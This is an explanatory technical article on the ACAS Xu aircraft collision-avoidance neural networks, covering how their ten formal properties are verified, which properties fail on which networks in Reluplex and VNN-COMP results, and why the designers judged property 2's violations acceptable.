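# What property violations in the ACAS Xu neural networks mean

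## What do the ACAS Xu networks do, and what counts as a violation?

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to the ACAS X family, which the US Federal Aviation Administration, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and other organisations developed as the successor to TCAS, the system that large passenger and cargo aircraft carry worldwide. TCAS chooses its warnings using a long set of hand-written rules, while ACAS X uses a table of numbers that a computer optimised in advance. ACAS Xu's table of turning advice was too big for ordinary avionics, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it. The networks then became a common test case for formal verification, which tries to prove what a program will do on every possible input. Verification tools found inputs on which some of the networks break rules that researchers had written for them.

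### Inputs, advisories and scores

Every decision involves two aircraft: the *ownship*, which carries the system, and the *intruder*, which it must avoid. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the paper that first verified the networks, describes an encounter by seven quantities.

| Input | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Range (ρ) | distance from ownship to intruder, in feet |
| Bearing (θ) | angle to the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading |
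| Relative heading (ψ) | the intruder's heading, measured from the ownship's heading |
| Ownship speed | feet per second |
| Intruder speed | feet per second |
| Tau (τ) | seconds until the two aircraft lose vertical separation |
| Previous advisory | the instruction given one step earlier |

Angles are in radians and run counterclockwise from −π to π. An intruder directly ahead has a bearing of 0, and if it is flying straight at the ownship, its relative heading is close to π or −π. Tau represents the vertical dimension. When tau is 0, only horizontal distance separates the aircraft.

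The output is five scores, one for each *advisory*. Clear of conflict (COC) means that no avoiding turn is needed. Weak left and weak right are turns at 1.5 degrees per second, strong left and strong right at 3 degrees per second. A score is a cost, so the lowest score wins and a maximal score marks the worst action. (Some of the literature flips the sign. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, treat the scores as values, and there the highest wins.)

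The onboard system needs all five scores, not only the best one, because its sensors are noisy and it averages the scores over a weighted set of possible states. When there are several intruders, it also combines the scores from each.

### Where the table comes from

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the version of the system that issues climbs and descents. The designers began by assigning a large penalty to a near mid-air collision, a small one to an alert, and another to reversing an advisory. They combined these penalties with a model of how likely each next position is, given the present position and the advisory. The result is a Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken.

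A method called dynamic programming then finds the cheapest advisory for every state on a grid. It works backwards. At the moment of potential collision the costs are known, since the aircraft have either collided or not. One step earlier, the computer takes each advisory in turn, averages the costs of the states that might follow, weighted by their probability, and adds the cost of the advisory itself. The lowest total becomes the cost of that state, and the computer moves back another step. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the general rule in terms of rewards. Written with costs, it is:

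Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the score of advisory a in state s, C is the immediate cost, and T is the probability that state s′ comes next. The sum is over all possible next states, and the minimum is over the advisories available in each one. The discount factor γ makes the calculation converge.

The scores depend on the previous advisory because switching advisories carries a penalty. The ACAS Xu table adds an extra penalty to COC when the previous advisory was a turn and the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other if they flew straight on.

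The table also balances safety against nuisance alerts, which can produce odd-looking advice. Kochenderfer and colleagues plot a simplified example in which the best action with less than five seconds to a collision is not to alert. The model pilot in that example takes exactly five seconds to respond, so an alert would be penalised without helping. This table therefore breaks the rule "always alert when a collision is imminent", even though the optimisation worked perfectly.

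### From one table to 45 networks

Dynamic programming over the full ACAS Xu grid produces a table of hundreds of gigabytes. The developers thinned it by a factor of 180, mostly by dropping states where the scores change smoothly. That left 120 million states with five scores each, which still take up more than 2 GB. A modern computer could easily hold this, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so Julian and colleagues wanted something that would run on legacy equipment. They estimated that anything under 120 MB would be small enough.

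In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues had already trained a single network to approximate the table. It replaced 600 million numbers with 600,000 and took up 2.4 MB. But it was slow. In the 2018 tests it took about 50 times as long as a table lookup, and the system may have to handle 30 intruders within one second. The remedy was to train a separate small network for each combination of tau and previous advisory, so that each evaluation uses only one small network. Together the networks need less than 3 MB.

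There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories (COC, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, in that order) and nine values of tau (0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds). N(x,y) is the network for the x-th previous advisory and the y-th tau. For example, N(2,3) is used when the last advisory was weak left and tau is 5 seconds. The previous advisory and tau are two of the seven inputs, so each network takes only the other five. It passes them through six hidden layers with 300 nodes in total. Each node computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and then applies a *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0.

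The table holds scores only at its grid points, and for any state in between, the system uses the nearest grid point. A network is a continuous function that computes scores for every state, so even one that imitates the table very well will differ from it somewhere between the grid points, though not always for the worse.

Katz and colleagues call these 45 networks an early prototype, and Julian and Kochenderfer add that the training data came from an early version of the table. The networks are not the standardised ACAS Xu, which was defined in December 2020 by RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020) in the United States and EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standard (MOPS) for ACAS Xu* (2020) in Europe. These standards prescribe the system's algorithms, according to the scope text on GlobalSpec, a catalogue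 of engineering standards. The accompanying GlobalSpec entry for the algorithm design refers to optimised lookup tables and lists one module for climbs and descents and another for turns, whereas the prototype networks cover only turns.

The tables have also changed. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) uses the certified tables and counts nearly 90 million states for each of the five previous advisories. The table that the prototype networks were built to compress had 120 million states in total. A counterexample in a prototype network is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a fault in the certified system.

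### Properties and counterexamples

A *property* consists of a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. A network satisfies the property if the condition holds at every point in the region. A point where the condition fails is a *counterexample*, and a single counterexample means the network violates the property.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties, which later work has reused. Property 1 sets an upper limit on the COC score when the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship. Property 2 requires that, in the same situation, COC is never the worst-scoring advisory. Several others specify which advisory must score best. Each property comes with a list of the networks it applies to.

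Property 3 makes a good example. In words, if the intruder is directly ahead and coming towards the ownship, COC must not win. In numbers, the region is:

- range between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- bearing between −0.06 and 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees either side of the nose
- relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, so within about 2.4 degrees of exactly opposite
- ownship speed of at least 980 feet per second
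- intruder speed of at least 960 feet per second

The condition is that the COC score is not the lowest of the five. The property applies to 42 networks, all except N(1,7), N(1,8) and N(1,9), which cover cases where the previous advisory was COC and vertical separation will last at least another minute.

Testing cannot prove such a property, because the region contains infinitely many points. A verifier instead searches for an input that *breaks* the rule. For property 3, it looks for five numbers inside the bounds for which the COC score is no higher than any of the other four. If such an input exists, the query is *satisfiable* (SAT) and the property is violated. If none exists, the query is *unsatisfiable* (UNSAT) and the property is proved. These terms are easy to misread, because SAT is the bad result. If the search runs out of time, the property is neither proved nor shown to be violated.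 The query for property 3 was UNSAT on all 42 networks.

The ReLUs make the search hard. The rest of the network is linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, would handle it easily. But each ReLU either passes its value through or returns 0, so 300 of them give up to 2^300 combinations. Reluplex, the algorithm Katz and colleagues named their paper after, avoids most of these cases by letting the ReLU rule fail temporarily while it adjusts the numbers. It splits the problem in two and tries both possibilities only after several failed attempts to repair the same node.

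The paper's example is a toy network with one input, two hidden nodes and one output. The question is whether the output can lie between 0.5 and 1 when the input is between 0 and 1. It can, because the output equals the input over that range.

1. Reluplex starts with every value at 0. The output is out of bounds, so it raises the output to 0.5.
2. For the sums to add up, the first hidden node must now send out 0.5. But that node is still receiving 0, which breaks the ReLU rule, so Reluplex raises the incoming value to 0.5.
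3. That in turn forces the network's input to 0.5. The second hidden node now receives −0.5 and correctly sends out 0.

All the constraints hold, and the answer is SAT with an input of 0.5. It took no splitting at all.

Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the input it provides through the network and looking at the scores. An UNSAT answer is reliable only if the solver carried out the whole search correctly. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and they acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness, even with their checks on rounding error.

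### Three explanations of a violation

A genuine counterexample shows that a network and a property are incompatible, but not whether the error is in the network, the property or the table.

The most obvious possible cause of a violation is the training. In a *compression error*, the network breaks the property at an input where the table satisfies it. This can happen easily because in many states the best and second-best advisories have nearly equal scores, and a small error in either score is enough to swap them. Katz and colleagues attributed one of their counterexamples, for property 8, to a discrepancy with the table and proposed retraining the network.

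Alternatively, the network may have copied the table accurately, and the table itself violates the property. This is an *inherited violation*. Better training would not fix it, and might make the violation more reliable. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties against the certified tables and found that the tables violate some of them.

Finally, the property may forbid behaviour that the designers find acceptable, which makes it an *over-strict property*. Katz and colleagues judged the many violations of property 2 acceptable.

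If the table used to train the network is available, looking up the counterexample in it helps to distinguish a compression error from an inherited violation, though the table only has entries at grid points. A lookup can't show whether a property is over-strict, because that depends on what the designers wanted. The labels can also overlap. A violation may well be inherited *because* the property is over-strict, as with the table that issues no alert in the last five seconds.

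A violation is not necessarily dangerous, because checking a property is an *open-loop* test, which examines one output of one network at one instant. Flight is *closed-loop*, meaning the system decides again every second and the aircraft move between decisions. Safety depends on whether the aircraft end up in a near mid-air collision, with less than 500 feet between them horizontally when vertical separation is lost. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, observe that most work on the networks has checked only open-loop properties. Julian and Kochenderfer describe such properties as sanity checks that do not guarantee safety over time.

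The system that Julian and colleagues describe adds penalties to the networks' raw scores in flight, for instance to stop a strong turn from ending too early. So the advisory with the best raw score at a counterexample might not be the one the aircraft receives.

Property 3 shows how different the two questions can be. At the speeds in its region, the aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they pass each other in under a second. Even an immediate strong turn would move the ownship sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. If the aircraft are also at the same height, anything that could prevent a collision had to happen earlier, at ranges the property does not cover. Satisfying all ten properties would not be very reassuring either, because only properties 1 to 4 are relevant for 40 of the 45 networks, and their regions are small parts of the input space.

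## Which properties fail, on which networks, and are the counterexamples genuine?

Seven of the ten properties hold on every network that Katz and colleagues assigned to them, while properties 2, 7 and 8 each fail on at least one. The first verdicts came from the Reluplex tool in 2017, but it ran out of time on five queries, and one of its counts does not match later results. The most recent verdicts come from VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which research teams run their verification tools on the same problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the July 2026 edition.

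| Property | In plain words | Networks | Reluplex, 2017 | VNN-COMP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship, the COC score is at most 1,500 | all 45 | held on 41, timed out on 4 | holds on all 45 |
| 2 | In the same situation, COC is not the worst advisory | the 36 where the previous advisory was a turn | held on 1, failed on 35 | holds on 2, fails on 34 |
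| 3 | If the intruder is directly ahead and oncoming, COC is not the best advisory | 42 (not N(1,7), N(1,8) or N(1,9)) | held on all | holds on all |
| 4 | If the intruder is directly ahead and flying the same way but more slowly, COC is not the best advisory | the same 42 | held on all | holds on all |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, strong right is best | N(1,1) | held | holds |
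| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, COC is best | N(1,1) | held | holds |
| 7 | If vertical separation will last a long time, a strong turn is never best | N(1,9) | timed out | fails |
| 8 | If vertical separation will last a long time and the previous advisory was weak left, the best advisory is weak left or COC | N(2,9) | failed | fails |
| 9 | If the intruder is near, strong left is best, even after a weak right | N(3,3) | held | holds |
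| 10 | If the intruder is far away, COC is best | N(4,5) | held | holds |

The competition's results number the ACAS Xu queries but do not name the networks. The last column is based on the assumption that the numbers run through property 1 from N(1,1) to N(5,9), then properties 2, 3 and 4 in the same order, and finally properties 5 to 10. The results fit this order well. For instance, the competition also ran properties 3 and 4 on the three networks that Katz and colleagues had exempted, and in this order those three networks are the only ones that fail either property.

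Some of the plain descriptions are broader than the regions they describe. Property 6 covers only intruders at least 0.7 radians (40 degrees) off the ownship's nose and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction, though its description suggests any distant intruder. Property 10 is narrower still, covering only intruders on the left that are at least 36,000 feet away. Property 7 covers every bearing, every relative heading and every range up to 60,760 feet. Katz and colleagues attribute their timeout on Property 7 to this large domain and to the particular network.

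### How later tools settled the timeouts

Reluplex took 394,517 seconds, or about four and a half days, to prove property 1 on the 41 networks it finished. In the 2026 competition most of the 13 tools proved it on all 45, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, needed less than three seconds for each network. (The hardware was also much newer, and earlier tools may well have settled these queries first.)

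Most of the leading tools compute bounds, which are limits that each score cannot exceed anywhere in a box of inputs. They do this by passing the whole box through the network at once, layer by layer. If the limits are tight enough, they prove the property. Otherwise, the tool splits the problem into smaller pieces and checks each one.

A small example shows why splitting helps. Suppose a network has one input x, between −1 and 1, and two hidden nodes, which compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The output is their sum, and we want to prove that it never exceeds 1.5.

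1. Each hidden node lies between 0 and 1, so the simplest bound on the output is 2. That is not good enough.
2. Now split the box at 0. When x is between 0 and 1, the second node is always 0, so the output is at most 1.
3. When x is between −1 and 0, the first node is always 0, and again the output is at most 1.

The property holds on both halves, so it holds everywhere. The loose bound came from assuming that both nodes could reach 1 at the same time, which they can't.

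Tools can split on the inputs, as here, or on individual ReLUs, as Reluplex does. Splitting on the inputs is practical for ACAS Xu because each network has only five, whereas an image classifier may have thousands.

Property 7 needed a different approach because it is false, so splitting could not have proved it. Six of the tools found a counterexample on N(1,9), and α,β-CROWN, the overall winner of the competition, took 0.37 seconds. Many tools first look for a counterexample, either by trying sample inputs or by following the network's gradient towards a violation, and attempt a proof only if that fails. Finding a counterexample to property 8 also became much faster, falling from about 11 hours with Reluplex to less than a second with α,β-CROWN.

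### 35 failures of property 2, or 34?

Katz and colleagues reported that property 2 held on one of its 36 networks and failed on the other 35. In the 2026 results, it holds on two, N(3,3) and N(4,2), and fails on the other 34. The later count looks right, because five tools proved the property for N(3,3), six proved it for N(4,2), and no tool found a valid counterexample on either.

It is less clear what went wrong in 2017. Katz and colleagues do not name the one network on which the property held, and Ladner and colleagues do not discuss the difference. One plausible cause is rounding error. Reluplex repeatedly rearranges a large system of equations, adding a little error each time. The implementation checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt the equations if it exceeded 10⁻⁶. This keeps the error small, but Reluplex could still accept an input as a counterexample when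 its COC score is only almost the highest.

N(3,3) and N(4,2) are also the sort of networks where this might happen. Vibecheck, the competition's runner-up, took 18 and 8 seconds to prove property 2 on them, compared with 5 seconds or less for most of its ACAS Xu proofs. A slow proof often means that the property comes close to failing somewhere in the region, where a tiny error could change the answer.

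But this is only a guess. Someone may have miscounted, or the networks may have changed slightly when researchers converted them to a different file format. Katz and colleagues put their code and experiments online, so one could check by rerunning the 36 queries and feeding each reported counterexample back into its network.

The discrepancy matters little overall. With 34 failures of property 2, plus the failure of property 7 on N(1,9), 35 of the 45 networks violate at least one property that Katz and colleagues meant them to satisfy. Property 8 adds no new network, because N(2,9) also violates property 2. The ten exceptions are N(1,1) to N(1,8), N(3,3) and N(4,2). Most of these failures may not be worrying, since the designers judged the failure of property 2 acceptable.

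### What the competition counts

The VNN-COMP benchmark has 186 *instances*, each of which pairs one property with one network. Properties 1 to 4 run on all 45 networks, which gives 180, and properties 5 to 10 run on one network each. In 2026, 139 instances held and 47 failed:

| Property | Instances | Failures | Failures on the networks originally assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 45 | 39 | 34 |
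| 3 | 45 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 45 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 186 | 47 | 36 |

The original assignments would give only 171 instances. Following later work by Katz and colleagues, the competition adds 15 that the group left out in 2017, and 11 of those fail. The extra failures are property 2 on N(1,2) to N(1,6), and properties 3 and 4 on N(1,7), N(1,8) and N(1,9). If we count them, only N(1,1), N(3,3) and N(4,2) pass everything. The figure of 47 overstates how often the networks break the properties as first written.

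*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous edition. The 2026 benchmark is still labelled "acasxu_2023", which suggests that the networks and properties have not changed since 2023. If so, the true number of failing instances in 2025 was also 47, regardless of how many each tool found.

Two newer benchmarks in the 2026 competition also have ACAS Xu in their names and are easy to confuse with this one. All 50 instances fail in the benchmark on monotonicity, as do 4 of the 50 in the benchmark with "isomorphic" in its name. None of these 54 failures is a counterexample to the ten standard properties.

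### Replaying a counterexample

Replaying a reported counterexample takes milliseconds and involves four steps:

1. Convert the input to the units the network expects.
2. Confirm that the input lies inside the property's region.
3. Run the correct one of the 45 networks on it.
4. Compare the five scores with the property's condition.

The first step is necessary because the networks do not work directly in feet and radians. Before an input goes in, one subtracts a fixed mean and divides by a fixed range, both of which are in the header of the network file. For the distance to the intruder, the mean is 19,791.091 feet and the range is 60,261 feet. Properties 1 and 2 apply from a distance of 55,947.691 feet, which becomes:

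(55,947.691 − 19,791.091) / 60,261 = 0.6

The same conversion turns the minimum ownship speed of 1,145 feet per second into 0.45, and the maximum intruder speed of 60 feet per second into −0.45. These round numbers suggest that Katz and colleagues picked the limits in scaled units, which would explain why the distance looks odd in feet.

The network's output scores are also scaled. Multiplying them by about 373.95 and adding about 7.52 recovers the original values. The limit of 1,500 in property 1 is therefore about 3.99 in the network's own units, and comparing the raw output with 1,500 would almost certainly miss a real violation. The other nine properties only compare scores with each other, and scaling doesn't change the order of the scores because all five use the same two constants.

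Using the exact input is important because rounding a counterexample to four decimal places for publication gives a slightly different encounter. A change of 0.0001 in the scaled distance moves the intruder by about six feet. This usually won't matter, but it might if the counterexample is near the edge of the property's region or if two scores are nearly equal.

### Rounding errors and ties

Even with the exact input, two computers can compute different outputs for the same network. Floating-point arithmetic keeps a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. In 2025 the organisers found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another, which they had not seen in earlier competitions.

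They responded by scoring the results twice. The first scoring accepted a counterexample only if it broke the property with no tolerance when they replayed it, and the second allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. With the tolerance, the number of incorrect answers rose from 5 to 17 for the tool NeuralSAT, from 2 to 20 for CORA, and from 0 to 19 for NNV. Each tool's count of proved instances fell by exactly as much as its incorrect answers rose. Apparently, some proofs were marked incorrect because another tool had found a counterexample that *nearly* broke the property. These totals cover the competition's main track, so they don't show how many of the changes, if any, involved ACAS Xu.

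The 2026 rules try to avoid this problem. The organisers ignore the scores that a tool reports and use only its input, which must lie inside the region with no tolerance at all. They then run the network themselves, using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running neural networks. There are three possible outcomes:

- If the scores break the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and earns 10 points.
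- If they miss by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its 10 points, but the counterexample cannot overrule another tool's proof.
- Otherwise the answer is incorrect and costs 150 points.

For ACAS Xu, 0.0001 in the network's units is about 0.04 in the original score units, which is tiny compared with the limit of 1,500 in property 1. Still, Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a compromise. ONNX Runtime also rounds its results, and a different version might change whether a borderline input counts as a counterexample, so there may be no answer for that input that is right for every implementation.

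A related problem is whether COC counts as "the best advisory" when it ties for the lowest score with another advisory, such as weak left. Reluplex, as Katz and colleagues present it, handles conditions with ≤, ≥ and =, but not strict inequalities, so the query for property 3 counts a tie as a violation. This is reasonable, since the system might well choose COC in a tie.

Property 5 requires strong right to have the lowest score, and a tie for lowest arguably satisfies that. But without strict inequalities, the query has to check whether some other score is less than *or equal to* the score for strong right, so it also flags ties. A proof obtained this way is slightly stronger than the property requires. A counterexample might only be a tie, so the gap between the scores is worth checking as well as their order.

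### Wrong verdicts on these networks

In 2026 the organisers penalised 50 answers on the ACAS Xu benchmark. Agate, a new and unfinished tool, gave 46 of them. It received a penalty on every failing instance except property 7, and its developer blames a last-minute bug that corrupted the counterexamples before Agate reported them. Agate's verdicts on the penalised instances were apparently still correct.

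Another tool, ACT, received penalties on properties 5, 9 and 10. Other tools proved all three, so ACT must have reported violations that do not exist. The last penalty went to nnenum for property 2 on N(1,5), which does violate the property. Either nnenum reported that the property holds, or its counterexample failed the replay. The published results do not show which.

Replay cannot detect a false proof. If a tool reports that a property holds, the organisers accept this unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, received credit for 115 "holds" verdicts on ACAS Xu, although it only samples the network and searches for extreme scores, and its developer describes these verdicts as unsound. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

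For now, the main reason to believe the 139 "holds" verdicts is that five tools agree on them. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck gave the same verdict on all 186 instances, and NeuralSAT and nnenum also proved all 139. The tools are not completely independent, since many of them use the same bounding techniques, but they come from several groups. Vibecheck's code was written by an AI system, Claude Code, used by two researchers at Stony Brook University. A shared mistake is possible, but it would have to affect all five tools.

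The 47 failures are better supported, and most of them are clearly not rounding artefacts. SobolBox found valid counterexamples for 42 of them by sampling, without looking inside the networks, typically in less than half a second. Quick sampling would be very unlikely to hit a violation that existed only at isolated points or only because of an error in the last few digits, so in most cases the violations must fill a reasonable share of the property's region. The property 7 failure was one of the five that SobolBox missed, so its violations are probably rarer, though six other tools found one that the replay confirmed.

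## Why did the designers accept the failure of property 2?

Katz and colleagues report that property 2, the property violated most often, fails on 35 of its 36 networks (34 in later results). They say in a single sentence that this was "later determined to be acceptable behavior" because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. They do not name who made that judgement, but two of the paper's five authors, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, had helped to build the networks.

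The verdict seems reasonable as far as collisions go, because every intruder in the property's region is at least 44 seconds away. The explanation is weaker, because it shows why a network might advise a turn when the intruder is far off, which property 2 doesn't forbid.

### What property 2 requires

The region is:

- range of at least 55,947.691 feet, or about 9.2 nautical miles
- ownship speed of at least 1,145 feet per second
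- intruder speed of at most 60 feet per second
- any bearing and any relative heading

The condition is that COC does not have the highest of the five scores.

The networks' range input stops at 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles), so the intruder is always in a ring around the ownship that is less than a mile wide. The speed inputs stop at 1,200 feet per second, so the ownship is flying only slightly faster than sound travels at sea level. The intruder is an odd match for it, flying at 36 knots at most, which is too slow for most aeroplanes. It might be a helicopter, a balloon or a small drone.

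Property 2 is a weak requirement, since COC only has to avoid coming last. Here are three sets of made-up scores for a moment when the previous advisory was weak left:

| Case | COC | Weak left | Strong left | Weak right | Strong right | Advisory | Property 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | COC | holds |
| B | 4 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 | weak left | holds |
| C | 9 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 | weak left | fails |

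The aircraft gets the same advice in B and C. The four advisories other than COC are all turns, so a network that ranks COC worst must advise a turn. But it also advises a turn if it ranks COC second, third or fourth. N(3,3) and N(4,2), the two networks that satisfy property 2, may therefore still advise turns for very distant intruders.

The difference between B and C can still matter. The onboard system averages and combines scores, so a very high COC score in one state could tip the overall result towards a turn.

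Katz and colleagues list three kinds of behaviour that they wanted to prove: the system gives no unnecessary turning advisories, the alerting regions are uniform, and strong alerts do not appear when tau is high. Property 2 fits best under the first of these, which is mainly about nuisance. (They do warn, in the same passage, that a wrong advisory could lead to a collision.)

### Does the bias explain the failures?

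A designer has good reason to want some bias towards the previous advisory. With noisy sensors and no penalty for switching, the system might advise left for two seconds and then right for two seconds, which would leave the aircraft on its original heading. It might also end a turn as soon as the predicted paths looked clear, then restart it at the next reading. A thermostat avoids the same problem by turning the heating back on only when the room is a degree or so too cold.

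The lookup table has this bias because it penalizes switching and adds an extra penalty for COC after a turn. A network that imitates the table should learn the same bias. According to Katz and colleagues, a network can therefore advise something other than COC for a far-away intruder if the previous advisory was also not COC.

A bias towards repetition explains case B well. After a weak left, repeating the weak left incurs little penalty, so it beats COC. In case C, however, COC also loses to weak right and strong right, which reverse the turn, and the designers specifically wanted to discourage reversals. The bias gives *one* advisory an advantage over COC, but property 2 is violated only when all four turns score better than COC.

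The extra competition results are a bigger problem for the explanation. Property 2 also fails on N(1,2) to N(1,6), where the previous advisory was COC. A bias towards repetition should favour COC there, so we would expect no violations. Something else must be causing those five networks to rank COC last, and it could affect the other networks too.

The extra penalty on COC is one possible explanation, because it raises only COC's score. It applies only when the aircraft are on course to pass within 4,000 feet. At a range of 55,948 feet, the intruder must therefore lie within about 4.1 degrees of the direction in which the ownship is moving relative to it. This window covers 8.2 of 360 degrees, or 2.3% of all bearings, and slightly less at the outer edge of the region. The measured violation rates are similar, from below 1% to about 5%, but this may be a coincidence. One could test the explanation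 by calculating how close the aircraft would pass in each of a large sample of counterexamples. If the extra penalty is responsible, most should pass within 4,000 feet or not much more. The penalty would still not explain the violations in N(1,2) to N(1,6), because it applies only after a turn.

The other possible cause is approximation error. When the intruder is more than nine miles away, a one-second turn makes little difference to the risk of a collision, so all five scores may be close together. A small error in the network could then put them in almost any order. The designers' explanation would not cover failures caused this way.

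### What would an unnecessary turn do?

Suppose the intruder is straight ahead and coming towards the ownship, at the edge of the region. With the ownship at 1,145 feet per second and the intruder at 60, they close at 1,205 feet per second:

55,948 / 1,205 ≈ 46 seconds

Other speeds and distances in the region give between 44 and 56 seconds for aircraft on a collision course.

To avoid a near mid-air collision, the ownship has to miss by 500 feet. If the intruder is almost stationary, the necessary change of heading is:

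arcsin(500 / 55,948) ≈ 0.5 degrees

A weak turn, at 1.5 degrees per second, does this in a third of a second. The system makes a new decision every second, so the shortest weak turn it can order changes the heading by 1.5 degrees and moves the point of closest approach by nearly 1,500 feet, about three times as much as the ownship needs.

The ownship also doesn't need to turn right away. A strong turn needs to begin only about 4 seconds before the aircraft would meet, and a weak turn about 6 seconds before. These times correspond to distances of roughly 4,700 and 6,600 feet, and assume that the turn starts instantly and the intruder stays where it is. Real aircraft take time to roll into a turn, and a remote pilot might take several seconds to respond. But even if we allow another 10 seconds for this, the advisory could stay at COC for half a minute while the ownship flew straight on, and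 the ownship could still get out of the way.

So a turn at this distance is usually unnecessary, and leaving it out is harmless. Making the turn is mostly harmless too. If the ownship was going to pass 1,500 feet to one side of the intruder, one second of weak turn in the wrong direction would put it on a collision course, but it would then have about 45 more seconds to correct the mistake. A collision would follow only if the networks kept giving bad advice as the range fell. Property 2 covers only the start of that period, because an ownship flying directly at the intruder crosses the property's whole region in about 4 seconds.

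For 12 of the 34 networks that fail property 2, no turn is necessary even on a collision course, as long as tau is accurate. These networks are among N(x,7), N(x,8) and N(x,9), which are for cases where the aircraft will lose vertical separation in 60, 80 or 100 seconds. If both aircraft fly straight, the ownship will be at least 4,300 feet beyond the intruder after 60 seconds, whatever their exact speeds and starting distance.

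In practice, the failure is probably a nuisance. After a weak-left advisory, the system uses the weak-left network for the next decision, and the bias makes another weak left more likely. The aircraft would be 15 degrees off course after 10 seconds and 30 degrees after 20. This wastes time and fuel and might take the aircraft towards other traffic. But the turn also changes the intruder's bearing, which may well move the encounter out of the violating region and end the turn.

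### How much of the region violates the property?

A counterexample doesn't show whether the violations fill half the region or one tiny corner. To measure how much they fill, *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) treats the region as a very fine grid of points and defines the *violation rate* as the number of violating inputs divided by the number of all inputs in the region.

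Their exact method uses a verifier to check whether a box of inputs contains a violation and whether it contains a point that satisfies the property. If it contains both, the method cuts the box in half and checks each half the same way. Eventually every piece contains either only violations or none, and the total size of the violating pieces gives the violation rate. On a toy network with two inputs and a grid of 10,201 points, the method counted 8,951 violations, or 87.7%. On the ACAS Xu networks, it had not finished after 24 hours.

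They therefore developed an approximate method called CountingProVe. Instead of counting the whole box, it counts one small piece and scales up:

1. Sample points from the box and keep the ones that violate the property.
2. Pick one of the five inputs and cut the box at the median of the violating points, so that about half of the violations lie on each side.
3. Choose one side at random and discard the other.
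4. Move on to the next input and cut again, until the remaining piece is small enough for an exact count. For ACAS Xu this took at least 45 cuts.
5. Scale the result back up to the whole box.
6. Repeat everything 350 times and keep the lowest estimate.

The scaling in step 5 uses the formula

estimate = 2^(s − β) × r × α₁ × α₂ × … × αₛ

where s is the number of cuts, r is the violation rate in the final piece, and each α is the fraction of the box that one cut kept. The factor 2^s is there because each cut should have thrown away half of the violations. β is a small safety margin, which Marzari and colleagues set to 0.02.

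As a one-dimensional example, suppose the input runs from 0 to 1 and every value below 0.04 is a violation, so the true rate is 4%. We make a single cut and ignore β for now.

- If the cut is at the median, 0.02, and we keep the left side, then r is 100% and α is 0.02. The estimate is 2 × 100% × 0.02 = 4%.
- If we keep the right side, r is 0.02 / 0.98 and α is 0.98. The estimate is again 4%.
- If the sampling was poor and the cut is at 0.01, the left side gives 2% and the right side gives 6%.

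A bad cut can therefore make a single estimate too high or too low, but the two sides still average 4%. This is why the method needs a random choice in step 3.

The guarantee comes from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity that is never negative can exceed its average by a given factor. The safety margin lowers the average estimate to 2^(−0.02), or 98.6%, of the true rate, so the chance that a single estimate is too high is at most 98.6%, which is almost no guarantee. But the lowest of 350 estimates is too high only if all 350 are, and the chance of that is at most 0.986^350, or about 0.8%. To get an upper bound, CountingProVe computes a lower bound for the inputs that satisfy the property and subtracts it from 100%.

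For N(2,7), the network for a previous advisory of weak left and a tau of 60 seconds, the violation rate was between 2.35% and 5.22%. Marzari and colleagues also express the lower bound as at least 23,547 violating points, but that count depends on the grid spacing, so the percentage is more useful. They ran the method on 34 networks, which took about four hours per network. N(2,7) had the highest lower and upper bounds, so on each of the others at least 94.8% of the region satisfies the property.

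The list of 34 is meant to include only networks that violate property 2, but it appears to include N(3,3) by mistake. It gives N(3,3) a violation rate between 0% and 2.54%, while a separate check in the same paper found that N(3,3) has no violations. The list also omits N(5,3), which fails in the 2026 competition. Its violations may be so rare that earlier searches missed them.

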